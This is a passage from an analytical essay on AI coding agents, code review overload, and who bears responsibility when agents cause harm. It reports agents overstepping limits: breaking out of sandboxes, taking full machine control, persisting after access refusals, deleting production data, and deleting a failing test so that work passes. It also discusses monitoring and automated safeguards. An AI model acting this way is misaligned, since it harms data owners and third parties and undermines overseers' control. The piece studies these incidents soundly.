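Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the agents involved in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that a model OpenAI sells could take part in such an attack when its usual safeguards were missing. It doesn't show whether Sol is safer than the research model, because that depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.

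OpenAI has tried to measure how much those safeguards help. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, it found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. Its automated reviewer, which checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI re-examined. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and they describe its own products. A business that builds its own harness around the same model may get less protection. OpenAI recommends the automated reviewer to customers of its coding agent, Codex, but does not require them to use it.

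Even a hundredfold reduction can leave many cases if there are enough runs. Suppose these safeguards cut the share of runs that overstep their limits from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. A million runs a day would still produce ten such cases a day. Ordinary customers rarely ask for hacking, so their rate may be much lower, but their agents often work next to live data, while OpenAI's agents had to get out of a sandbox first.

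The conditions of the test therefore make it a poor guide to how often customers' agents will overstep. The test is more useful for understanding what leads them to do so, because agents also overstepped in similar circumstances during work unrelated to hacking. In May, OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet but accidentally gave it no access to the files it needed. The agent kept trying and attempted to break through to the internet. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The agents that got into the Medicare portal were doing research, and they carried on after the site refused them access.

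PocketOS's agent did much the same after its login problem, in a product that customers had paid for. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that most monitoring looks for big, obvious spikes in activity, when it should look for "persistence past a refusal". An operator could set up such a check without knowing how a developer tests its models. It would probably raise many false alarms, because programmers also often try another login when the first one fails.

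## Whether a person can still check the work

Blaming a programmer for a fault in an agent's code assumes that the programmer could have found it. The dental clinics' appointments page let any logged-in patient read another patient's records, and the fault was easy to find for anyone who looked at the right few lines. A programmer who missed it in a day's output of 300 lines would probably have been careless, but it is much harder to say the same of one who had 4,500 lines to check.

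All three views depend on whether a person can still check the work. Supporters of the amplification view count checking as part of the user's reasonable care, so it has to be possible. People who expect more harm from the systems themselves think users will become less able to check as agents do more. The harder it gets for users to check the work, the stronger the case for expecting precautions from developers and employers.

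### More code than people can read

Anthropic, an extreme example, reported in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* adds that each engineer contributed, on average, over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in publicizing the 90% figure because it sells Claude Code.

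Public projects have seen smaller increases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research projects on GitHub and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. By June 2026, reviewers were commenting at 36% of the early-2024 rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and at 46% on the rest. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since good code needs few of them, but the rate fell in both groups, as one would expect if the same tired people were reviewing everything.

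The study also found that reviewers looked at AI-assisted pull requests less often, but this gap disappeared in results weighted by contributor. Accounts that used automation to submit large numbers of pull requests had a review rate below 30%. This suggests that the problem is volume more than AI authorship.

The GitHub programmers' commits grew much faster than their releases, and people elsewhere have also gained more code than finished work. *Agentic Code Review* cites 2025 data from the analytics company GitClear in which daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a mid-sized company where managers ordered staff to double their output with AI. The reviewing load grew to match, and AI review largely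 replaced human review.

A short calculation shows when reading stops being possible. Suppose that a programmer used to write 100 lines a day and that a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Programmers spend a little over six hours a week on reviews, by an older estimate that Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) cite in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. Allow them ten hours, or two hours a day, and each can read 400 lines a day. If each programmer's agents produce N lines a day, and N is more than 400:

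Unread share = 1 − 400/N

| Growth in output | Lines per programmer per day | Lines read with care | Unread share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| 2.8 times, as in the GitHub AI projects | 283 | 283 | 0% |
| 8.4 times, as Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents | 840 | 400 | 52% |
| 45 times, as at Anthropic | 4,500 | 400 | 91% |

Reading all 4,500 lines would take 22.5 hours. The starting figure of 100 lines is a guess, and some code needs only a glance, but a reviewer would have to read more than eleven times faster to finish in two hours. A good reviewer can do better than the table suggests by going straight to the dangerous parts, such as the code that decides who may see a record, but only if they know where those parts are.

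A defender of the amplification view can reply that nobody has to accept 4,500 lines a day. That is a fair point when a freelancer publishes unread code to save time, but less so when an employee's manager has set the pace.

### Agreeing with the machine

Code that somebody reads may still get little scrutiny. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and check it less than one otherwise would. According to *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, code makes this worse because a language model produces the most probable text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong.

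Gao and colleagues asked 34 people to accept or reject real code changes, each shown with a model's recommendation. Participants agreed with the recommendation least often when they saw it alone, and 89% of the time when they also saw the model's review comments. When the system also highlighted and explained the lines behind its judgement, participants trusted it more, giving it 3.99 out of 5, but agreed with its recommendation less often than with comments alone. Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to question.

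Agreeing 89% of the time isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because the advice may usually have been right. A better test is how often people accept bad advice. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested this by having 385 participants review a change that included a correct or incorrect proposed revision. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a person or an AI made no detectable difference. So people may accept bad advice more because they take whatever answer is available when code is hard to follow than because they especially trust machines. This is still a problem for reviewers of AI code, who get many such answers.

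An automated review can also draw attention away from faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) compared how 29 professional programmers reviewed code with and without an automated review. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), those who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) adds that they found more of the minor faults but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The models in that experiment are now old, and a better model would presumably point out more of the faults.

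Better tools may not reduce reviewers' work, though. After projects on GitHub adopted Copilot's automated reviewer, people submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). Reviewers may also get worse with less practice. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes a loop in which hurried reviews leave people understanding less of the code, which makes their next reviews worse. That loop is plausible, but the theory is based on opinions from programmers' discussions rather than measurements of skill.

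### Testing without reading

Some programmers have stopped trying to read all the code their AI tools write. On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, an influential book on writing readable code, said that he reads none of the code his agents write, because he sees this as the only way to benefit from their speed. He surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints", meaning many kinds of tests and quality checks. Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes him comparing this to using a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions that nobody reviews either.

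Martin's practice has kept changing. By 19 August he was writing that he "barely" looked at the code (quoted in Goldsmith, 2026, *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*). In October the programmer Mark Seemann reported that Martin had "walked back on his harness use", apparently meaning the system of checks around the agents (Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). This doesn't necessarily mean he has gone back to reading the code.

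The compiler comparison has a weakness because English is less precise than a programming language. A compiler follows exact rules, so a programmer can work out from the source code what the machine will do. A request in English leaves a lot unsaid, and an agent may fill the same gap differently each time. Martin's tests are supposed to make up for this by specifying the behaviour he wants.

One of his methods, *mutation testing*, looks for gaps in the tests by making small changes to the code. In the train-ticket software, children under twelve pay half price. A mutation tool changes "under 12" in the code to "12 or under" and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, no test covers a twelve-year-old passenger, and the programmer knows to add one. But the tool can only alter code that exists. The appointments page had no code to check whose records it was showing, so the tool would have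 had nothing to alter. The page's tests could have run every line and passed unless somebody had thought to log in as a second patient. Seemann says the most common mistake with tests in general is failing to write one.

Code that passes its tests can also still fail on rare requests. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests all work, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 fail. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day could still fail up to 100 times a day. This estimate doesn't cover attacks, because attackers don't choose requests at random.

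Tests are even less useful if the agent that writes the code can also rewrite them, as the agent in the ticket example did when it deleted the failing test. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises Matteo Vaccari's proposal that people act as the agent's customers and take charge of the tests that describe what the software must do for them. They would store those tests as readable data, which is easier to protect from the agent. A programmer might write "a patient cannot open another patient's appointment" and store that rule where the agent cannot change it. This seems a better use of an hour than skimming thousands of lines of code, and it makes "reasonable care" a standard that a person can meet.

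Seemann asks who would answer for the failures that remain. He at first suspected that nobody can know whether unread code is correct, but then recalled that reading never caught every mistake either. He imagines a fully automated process that produces fewer faults than any human one but still lets a serious fault through. The programmer tells the judge that the AI wrote the bug. The judge replies, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you", because the programmer signed off on the release. This is a programmer's thought experiment rather than legal advice, but courts may plausibly assign responsibility without much regard to how people now make software. Seemann expects people to take that risk anyway. He compares it to Denmark's approval of Tesla's self-driving system in June 2026, which left the person behind the wheel responsible.

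His example also shows a problem with treating the use of unread code as careless in itself. Suppose careful reading lets through ten serious faults a year and a well-tested automated process lets through four. If programmers are punished only for faults in code they didn't read, they have a reason to keep reading it all themselves, even though that harms more people. It would make more sense to ask whether they chose good tests and took the known gaps seriously.

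### AI systems that check other AI systems

According to Goldsmith, Martin's agents check each other. One diagnoses problems, a second fixes them, a third audits the fixes, and a fourth repairs what the audit finds. Anthropic also uses automated checks, on a much larger scale. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform in August 2026, and that automated screening examined every action before it was carried out. The screening blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions made that month.

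That comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions, or roughly 700 a day. A team of people could review 700 cases a day, but more than 30 million would be too many. Automated checking therefore makes human review feasible, as long as it picks out the right cases. The number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

A second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one change in 100 contains a serious fault and an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. If its misses are unrelated to the kinds of fault the first agent makes, one change in 1,000 gets through with a serious fault. A second such reviewer would cut that to one in 10,000.

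Now suppose that half of the faults come from a blind spot that all three systems share, perhaps because they run on the same model. The reviewers always miss these faults. One reviewer then lets through 5.5 faulty changes in 1,000, and adding a second reduces this only to about 5.05. Further copies would barely help, and a single test that a person wrote to cover the blind spot would do more good than a hundred of them.

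An early mistake by one agent can also cause later agents to make errors. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an agent could link a small change to the wrong problem report. Other agents would then summarise the change incorrectly and choose a human reviewer with the wrong expertise.

Reviewing code with several models should reduce shared blind spots. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has an automated reviewer named Sashiko, and its maintainers run several leading models on each patch (a proposed change) to weed out invented problems (Hackaday, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, 2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, says the kernel's automated review tool outperforms human reviewers (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*). If so, a person who insists on reviewing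 code without such a tool may be taking less care than one who relies on it.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system's reputation, and with it the organisation that built or deployed it.

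Suppose the dental booking company asks a junior programmer, three months into the job, to approve an agent's changes. She gets 15 a day, averaging 300 lines each, or 4,500 lines a day. One change contains the faulty appointments page. The tests have passed and an AI reviewer has found nothing wrong, so she approves it. Weeks later, a patient opens a stranger's records, and the company tells the clinics that an employee failed to follow its review procedure.

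This is true if the procedure tells her to read every line, but that would have taken her 22.5 hours a day. She didn't choose the agent or the number of changes, and a newcomer may not know that the page needs a test with two patients. Her manager could have cut the agent's output or asked a senior colleague to write that test. She could have complained or refused, but at some risk to her job. Most of the blame belongs to the people who set up the arrangement.

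Her case would be different if she had only three changes to review that day and approved them all without opening them. Sometimes the person nearest the failure was careless, so an investigator needs to know how much work she had and how long she could spend on it, as well as whose name is on the approval. Either way, she could lose her job and her reputation, even if the company pays the clinics.

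Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to "user error", which could leave one employee with the blame. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If many engineers in a company stop reviewing code, their working conditions explain it better than their individual characters do.

Junior staff may be especially exposed. Engineers told Nolan that companies give juniors work that used to go to senior colleagues. In a 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior programmers but only 17% of juniors said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved. Nolan attributes the gap to juniors not yet seeing all the faults. If so, a junior can honestly believe she has checked something when she hasn't.

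Others may also judge her more harshly. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed 447 Microsoft engineers the same four pieces of code with different labels. An AI label had no detectable effect. But when the label named a junior author instead of a very senior one, the engineers rated the code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure. The differences were small, and the study measured ratings, not blame, but a manager looking for the cause of an outage may have the same bias.

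The engineers weren't very vigilant either. Some left no comments even on code in which the researchers had planted bugs, so the researchers required later participants to leave at least one comment.

### Rules that make the submitter answer

Most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI-written code, according to Hackaday. The Linux kernel accepts it, but as of early November 2026 its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation lists "Reviewing all AI-generated code" and "Taking full responsibility for the contribution" among the human submitter's duties. Submitters must also check the licence and add their own "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. AI agents must not add that line.

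Until October, the Linux kernel's rules also asked contributors to label patches that an AI tool had helped to write. LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the label, while the maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that 90% of contributors use language models. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the label off because they feared a backlash. That fear had some basis. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a Chinese technology company in which reviewers rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, mainly because reviewers who didn't use AI themselves gave lower ratings.

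The developer Laurent Pinchart objected to dropping the label without a replacement, arguing that a rule tells people what the project expects even if some cheat. Torvalds answered that he cares instead that people "understand what they are doing." Like Martin, he compared AI tools to compilers, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that contributors may use any tool they like as long as they know what their code does.

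It is hard to verify that contributors understand the code they submit, because a signature looks the same whether they do or not. In 2025 the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried that contributors who couldn't explain their patches would pass his questions on to the tool, LWN reported. AI can also help people understand code. Torvalds used a language model to make sense of a reported bug in code too obscure for him to follow, and a test program then confirmed that bug and found three more.

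No study has compared kernel faults with and without the responsibility rule, so whether it makes contributors more careful is a matter of judgement. It probably does for regular contributors, who want maintainers to accept their next patch. Torvalds has advised maintainers to give low priority to patches from people who don't know the kernel. The risk to future patches matters less to someone who submits only once, and nearly 800 people contributed for the first time in that cycle.

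The kernel's instructions for fixing bugs seem more likely than "taking full responsibility" to improve the work itself, because they can give a maintainer a reproduction to run. An AI assistant that finds a non-trivial bug must try to reproduce it, build the fix and confirm that it works, and must state plainly what it could not test.

Employers can also require reviewers to sign off on code without giving them time to read it carefully. A second review makes sense for a rare and dangerous step, such as giving someone access to Amazon's live systems. But if the company in the example required two reviewers for every change, each programmer would still have only two hours a day for reading, so together they could properly approve only 200 new lines per programmer a day. If the agents kept producing 4,500, two people would sign off on most of the code without reading it.

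## Whether anyone is to blame when a system acts unpredictably

A reviewer who signs off on code she had no time to read may get more blame than she deserves. The opposite problem arises when an agent causes harm that someone should answer for, but nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*.

Most of this debate goes back to Andreas Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote about lifts and robot dogs, but his conclusion would matter much more for agents that can delete a company's data.

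### How a learning machine could leave nobody to blame

Matthias starts from how responsibility is usually divided between a machine's maker and its operator. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could expect that. More complicated machines come with a manual that lists what they will do. The manual gives the operator control over the machine, and responsibility comes with that control.

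A machine that learns while it works can do things its manual doesn't describe. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. Nobody in the building gave a wrong command. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer also can't remove all such errors, because the system learns by making them.

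The argument has four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. Makers and users can neither fully predict nor fully control a system that learns.
3. The system itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when such a system does harm, there may be nobody to blame.

Matthias assumed without argument that machines can't deserve blame, because his paper is about the people around them. He thought that society would not give up such machines and that blaming people for what they couldn't control would be unjust, so morality and the law would have to deal with the gap another way. They already do this for some accidents. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, society bears the loss and blames no one.

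### A harmless goal and a harmful means

Suppose the dental booking company also stores the clinics' X-rays and asks its agent to reduce the monthly storage bill. The agent finds that images nobody has opened for two years take up most of the space and deletes them. Dentists compare new X-rays with old ones to see whether a shadow has grown, so some patients will get worse care. The company's goal was harmless, and nobody had suggested deleting anything.

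People don't usually need to foresee a particular act to deserve blame for it. A farmer who leaves a gate open can deserve blame without knowing which car his cattle will hit. Nobody knew that the agent would delete X-rays, so if blame did require that knowledge, Matthias would be right that nobody deserves it. But by late 2026 developers certainly knew that agents with wide permissions sometimes destroy data, and a company running one could easily have found out.

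Similarly, the company couldn't control each step the agent took, but it could control which steps were possible. It could have let the agent read the storage records without letting it delete anything, or asked for a list of possible savings first. The lift has to make some mistakes to learn, but the booking company's agent didn't need to delete X-rays.

Most coding agents also differ from the lift because the developer fixes the model's internal settings before release. This weakens the argument, since the developer can test the same model that customers will use. Still, no developer can test every combination of files, instructions and error messages that an agent will meet. Coding agents therefore fit Matthias's description of learning systems, whose makers hand over part of their control to the environment in which the machine works.

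Matthias also seems right to assume that the machine itself can't be blamed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, who likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death but intended nothing. An agent is less like a bullet than older software was, because it chooses between means, and OpenAI's agents even wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. But nobody knows how to punish an agent, and retraining the model is closer to repair than to punishment.

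A real gap in responsibility arises only if the company is more careful. Suppose the booking company lets the agent only move old images to cheaper storage, tries this on a copy first, and keeps a backup for 60 days. The agent converts the images to a smaller format as it moves them, which removes some faint detail. The files open normally. Four months later, a dentist looks for a hairline crack in an old X-ray and can't see whether it was there. The company could have kept its backup for longer, but some further precaution could have prevented almost any loss. If 60 days was reasonable and the developer also tested its model carefully, perhaps nobody deserves blame.

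### Blame for taking a known risk

Several philosophers think Matthias requires too much knowledge for responsibility. Peter Königs argues that people who deploy a system knowing it may do harm can be responsible for taking that risk, even if they couldn't have predicted what form the harm would take.

Matthias partly allows for this, accepting that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its product without a proper warning. But he dismisses statistics as an answer because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't let anyone predict what a particular lift will do. He seems to dismiss them too quickly, since the Hand formula needs only the probability of an accident, not a forecast of each one.

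Matthias also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no pathologist is available. Its makers designed it to err toward false alarms, since missing a cancer is worse. He doesn't blame them for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits, because society had decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. Those who blame people for known risks could agree, since this risk was reasonable. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many cases are like this. The clinics' patients, by contrast, never agreed to give an agent access to their X-rays.

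Blaming people for the risks they take doesn't settle how much luck should matter. Suppose an agent destroys data in one task out of 100,000, and 100 companies each give it 1,000 tasks a year with the same settings. On average, one company a year will lose its data. If the settings were careless, all 100 companies were equally careless, although most people would blame only the one whose customers suffered. If the settings were reasonable, nobody is to blame for the loss. So blaming people for the risks they take makes the responsibility gap much smaller, but the gap still includes harm from reasonable risks.

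Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, partly because holding people responsible can mean more than blaming them. We can also ask them to explain themselves, repair the damage or change how they work. Cooper and colleagues develop a similar idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain itself to another that can question and judge it. Setting up such a relationship requires deciding who must answer to whom, for what and under which circumstances. For example, the booking company might have to give the clinics a list of the lost images within two days, and the developer might have to give the booking company the records of the session, whether or not either was at fault.

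These duties would have been useful after the real incidents, in which outsiders often waited days or months for information. But whether anyone deserves a harsher consequence than having to explain is a separate question. A full explanation also may not exist. The developer can hand over every command and still be unable to say why the model deleted the images when it could have compressed them.

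### Control through supervision

Sven Nyholm argued that self-driving cars and military robots work together with people, not by themselves. People start, supervise and manage what the machines do. On his account, people can still have control even when a machine chooses its own means, just as the head of a department can control work that she never sees in detail.

This describes the storage job fairly well. The programmer set the goal, the company granted the permissions, and the model's developer could change the model for everyone. It describes OpenAI's July tests even better, because one company could do all three.

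It is harder to apply when several supervisors each control something different, because calling them all supervisors doesn't settle how much blame each should get. The programmer could have stopped the agent but couldn't retrain it, while the developer could retrain it but knew nothing about the X-rays.

Supervisors also need time. Matthias pointed out that people can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has information they lack, giving the example of a system that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. People therefore exercise most of their control over a coding agent before it starts, when they decide what it may touch. Blaming the person who was watching would often just put her in the moral crumple zone.

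### Gaps that may be acceptable

John Danaher instead argues that some responsibility gaps may be good for us. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody. Making such choices is a heavy burden, and letting a machine decide can spare people some of it.

Suppose malicious software is spreading through a hospital's network, and an AI security agent has a few seconds to disconnect either the pharmacy or the intensive-care records. Patients may suffer either way. If the engineer on duty had made that choice, she might regret it for years, even though she had done nothing wrong. It could be kinder to let the agent choose and blame nobody.

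Most harm from coding agents doesn't involve a tragic choice. Nobody faced a painful choice between the clinics' X-rays and the storage bill, for example. Under Danaher's argument, someone must also decide which choices are tragic enough to delegate, and a company that saves money by delegating them shouldn't decide alone. Even in the hospital, someone chose to give the agent that power. A harmed patient also needs treatment, and perhaps money, whether or not anyone is to blame.

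### Why nobody may come forward when someone is at fault

More often, somebody probably deserves blame but nobody answers for the harm. In 1996 Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues ask how machine learning has changed them.

The barrier she called *many hands* arises because the people closest to a failure often didn't make the decisions that led to it. Suppose an agent is writing a reminder service for the clinics and installs a free package for handling dates. The package gets the change to summer time wrong, and hundreds of patients arrive an hour late. A volunteer wrote the package, the model picked it, the harness installed it and a programmer accepted the result. Cooper and colleagues add that many people also built the model, often at another company that trained it for general use. But they consider tracing such a harm a solvable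 technical problem, and they recommend checks at every stage of building a system. In this example, a record of which packages the agent chose would make much of that tracing possible.

*Bugs* become a barrier when people treat them as inevitable, because then nobody seems to be at fault for any one of them. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, since even a good statistical model is sometimes wrong. For example, a coding agent may try to install a package whose name the model made up, and get malicious software that a criminal has published under that name. The provider can truthfully reply that all language models make things up. But the provider's harness could have refused to install a package that appeared last week and that hardly anyone uses. As Cooper and colleagues point out, an error that was once inevitable can become negligent when better tools could have prevented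 it.

An overall error rate can serve as the same kind of excuse. If a provider advertises that its agent gets 94% of changes right, it can describe any bad change as part of the expected 6%. That may be accurate, but people decided to sell an agent with that error rate, and other people decided to let its changes reach a live database.

The *computer as scapegoat* is a barrier because people tend to stop looking for explanations of a harm once they have found one. After PocketOS lost its data, the agent's "confession" got more attention than the token that allowed the deletion. Companies may make this more likely by giving an agent a name and a place on the staff chart, so that people blame the agent for a bad release and don't ask who approved its access.

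Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested how labelling AI as an employee affected 1,261 managers, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). The managers reviewed documents with planted errors. Each believed that the work came from an AI tool, a colleague named Alex or an AI team member named Alex-3. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable. The label made little difference across the whole group, but managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee checked the work 16% less intensively when it came from Alex-3 than when it came from a tool. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports that, among managers whose companies had made AI agents an established part of the organisation, the employee label also reduced the share of accountability they assigned to the manager by about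 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8. Because these effects appeared only in parts of the sample, they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

*Ownership without liability* describes companies that claim strong rights over their software while refusing responsibility for the harm it causes. A coding agent's provider may keep its test results secret while its terms make the customer responsible for every command. After losing the X-rays, the booking company couldn't find out whether the provider had seen the same behaviour before. This matters for the argument about knowledge, because a risk that seems unforeseeable to the customer may be familiar to the provider. Cooper and colleagues add that makers sometimes make the user a scapegoat, citing Tesla's response to accidents with its Autopilot system.

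### Whom people blame when an AI hacks a bank

Philosophers disagree about who deserves blame, but researchers can measure whom people do blame. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies with nearly 700 people in the UK and the US. Participants read a short story in which a man called Henry Brown uses a popular AI system, and hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank are then emptied through hacking. They rated how far each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved. Each party had its own scale from 0 to 100, so the ratings don't add up to 100.

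In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. They scored the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2 for causing the loss, and the AI 78.4 and Brown 45 for blame.

About 160 people took part in the second study, divided between three versions of the story. When Brown explicitly ordered the hacking, participants blamed him more, rating his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he set only the goal of getting money, they again blamed the AI more. In the third version, he told the AI that he wanted to raise funds for a political campaign but asked it for nothing, and it then decided to seek money and influence for itself. Participants still rated Brown's blame at 49.4, almost the same as when he had asked for money, though it's hard to see what he did wrong. Individual ratings varied widely, so some participants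 must have blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

The third study swapped the roles. Another 160 people read that an AI had told Brown to make money, and that he had hacked the bank, either on the AI's orders or on his own initiative. The table compares average blame in these stories with average blame in the original ones.

| Role in the story | Blame when a person has this role | Blame when an AI has it |
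|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacks the bank as ordered | 87 | 47 |
| Asks only for money | 50 | 26 |
| Decides to hack the bank to get it | 94 | 74 |

People got 20 to 40 points more than an AI in the same role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because different participants read the two sets of stories. The swapped version is also stranger, because the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and some participants may not have taken that seriously.

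### Adding the developer and splitting the system

The fourth study, with 159 people in the final sample, added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the developer had found in its own tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. Brown then ordered the hacking. Participants rated Brown's blame at 88, the developer's at 78 and the AI's at 49. In the other version, the developer hadn't tested the system properly, and Brown asked only for money, then went grocery shopping. The blame ratings were 82 for the developer, 68 for the AI and 36 for Brown.

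Brown's blame score had been 50 for the same request when the story didn't mention a developer. It fell even though leaving the AI unsupervised made his behaviour slightly worse. The AI's score didn't change significantly, so a careless developer seems to have taken blame away from Brown and not from the AI.

Carro and Lagnado say these results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an autonomous system does the harm. But Matthias argued that holding them responsible would be unjust, not that people wouldn't do it. The developer was also at fault in both versions, so the study can't show whom people would blame if everyone had been careful, which is when a gap would arise.

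In the fifth study, 160 people read that the AI had two parts: a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, the idea of stealing it came from the model, but participants gave the tool slightly more blame (79) than the model (70), and gave Brown 28. When he ordered the hacking, they gave him 93 and the two parts about 50 each. If people judge coding agents in the same way, they could blame a company that makes only the harness more than the developer whose model wrote the command.

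In all of these studies, paid online participants judged short stories that told them exactly what each party had done. Investigators of a real incident must work this out from incomplete records. More importantly, the studies show what people believe, and people can be wrong about who is to blame. Their beliefs still have consequences, because customers act on them and, as Carro and Lagnado note, legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense.

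### Who business leaders think should answer

Business leaders don't agree either. Wharton and the consultancy GBK Collective surveyed more than 1,000 of them for *The Adaptive Advantage*, which Knowledge at Wharton published in October as its *2026 AI Adoption Report*. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports who they held responsible for a serious mistake by an AI system. About a quarter chose the employee using it, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

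They may have been thinking of different failures, but even a single incident can support several of these answers. Entrepreneur reports that an employee at a large American retailer used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee made the mistake, but a manager could have insisted on a small trial, the risk team could have limited how many emails the system sent per hour, and the vendor could have built in such a limit.

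Few leaders chose the vendor, whereas participants in the bank studies blamed the developer heavily. But the two groups were asked different questions. In Carro and Lagnado's stories, the developer had been careless. The leaders were presumably thinking about how to divide work inside their own companies, so choosing a colleague to answer for a mistake doesn't mean that the vendor was blameless.

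Senior leaders asked this question most often say they have never thought about it, according to Jeremy Korst of GBK Collective, who co-wrote the study (Báo Hà Tĩnh, *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*). For now, many of them can point to whoever approved the work. In the same survey, 48% of managers let AI carry out work only after a person had approved it, and 35% used it only for suggestions and drafts. The other 17% let it act on its own with some monitoring or spot checks. Their companies have the most reason to name a responsible person in advance and let that person decide what the AI may do.

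## What courts, statutes, contracts and bills say

Naming a responsible person in advance settles who is accountable inside a company, but not whom an outsider can sue. The United States has no federal statute on harm by AI agents, as Dickinson Wright notes, so victims have to rely on older rules that judges and legislators wrote with people and ordinary products in mind.

Suppose the dental booking company asks its agent to find out why orders have stopped reaching a lab that makes crowns. The company has told the agent to work only on the company's own systems. When the lab's server refuses the connection, the agent finds an old password for the server in a log file, signs in and restarts a program. The restart corrupts a week's orders. The lab pays a security firm $40,000 to investigate and repair the damage, and loses $60,000 in business. The lab has no contract with the booking company,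 the firm that sold the agent or the developer of the model.

### One break-in under four kinds of law

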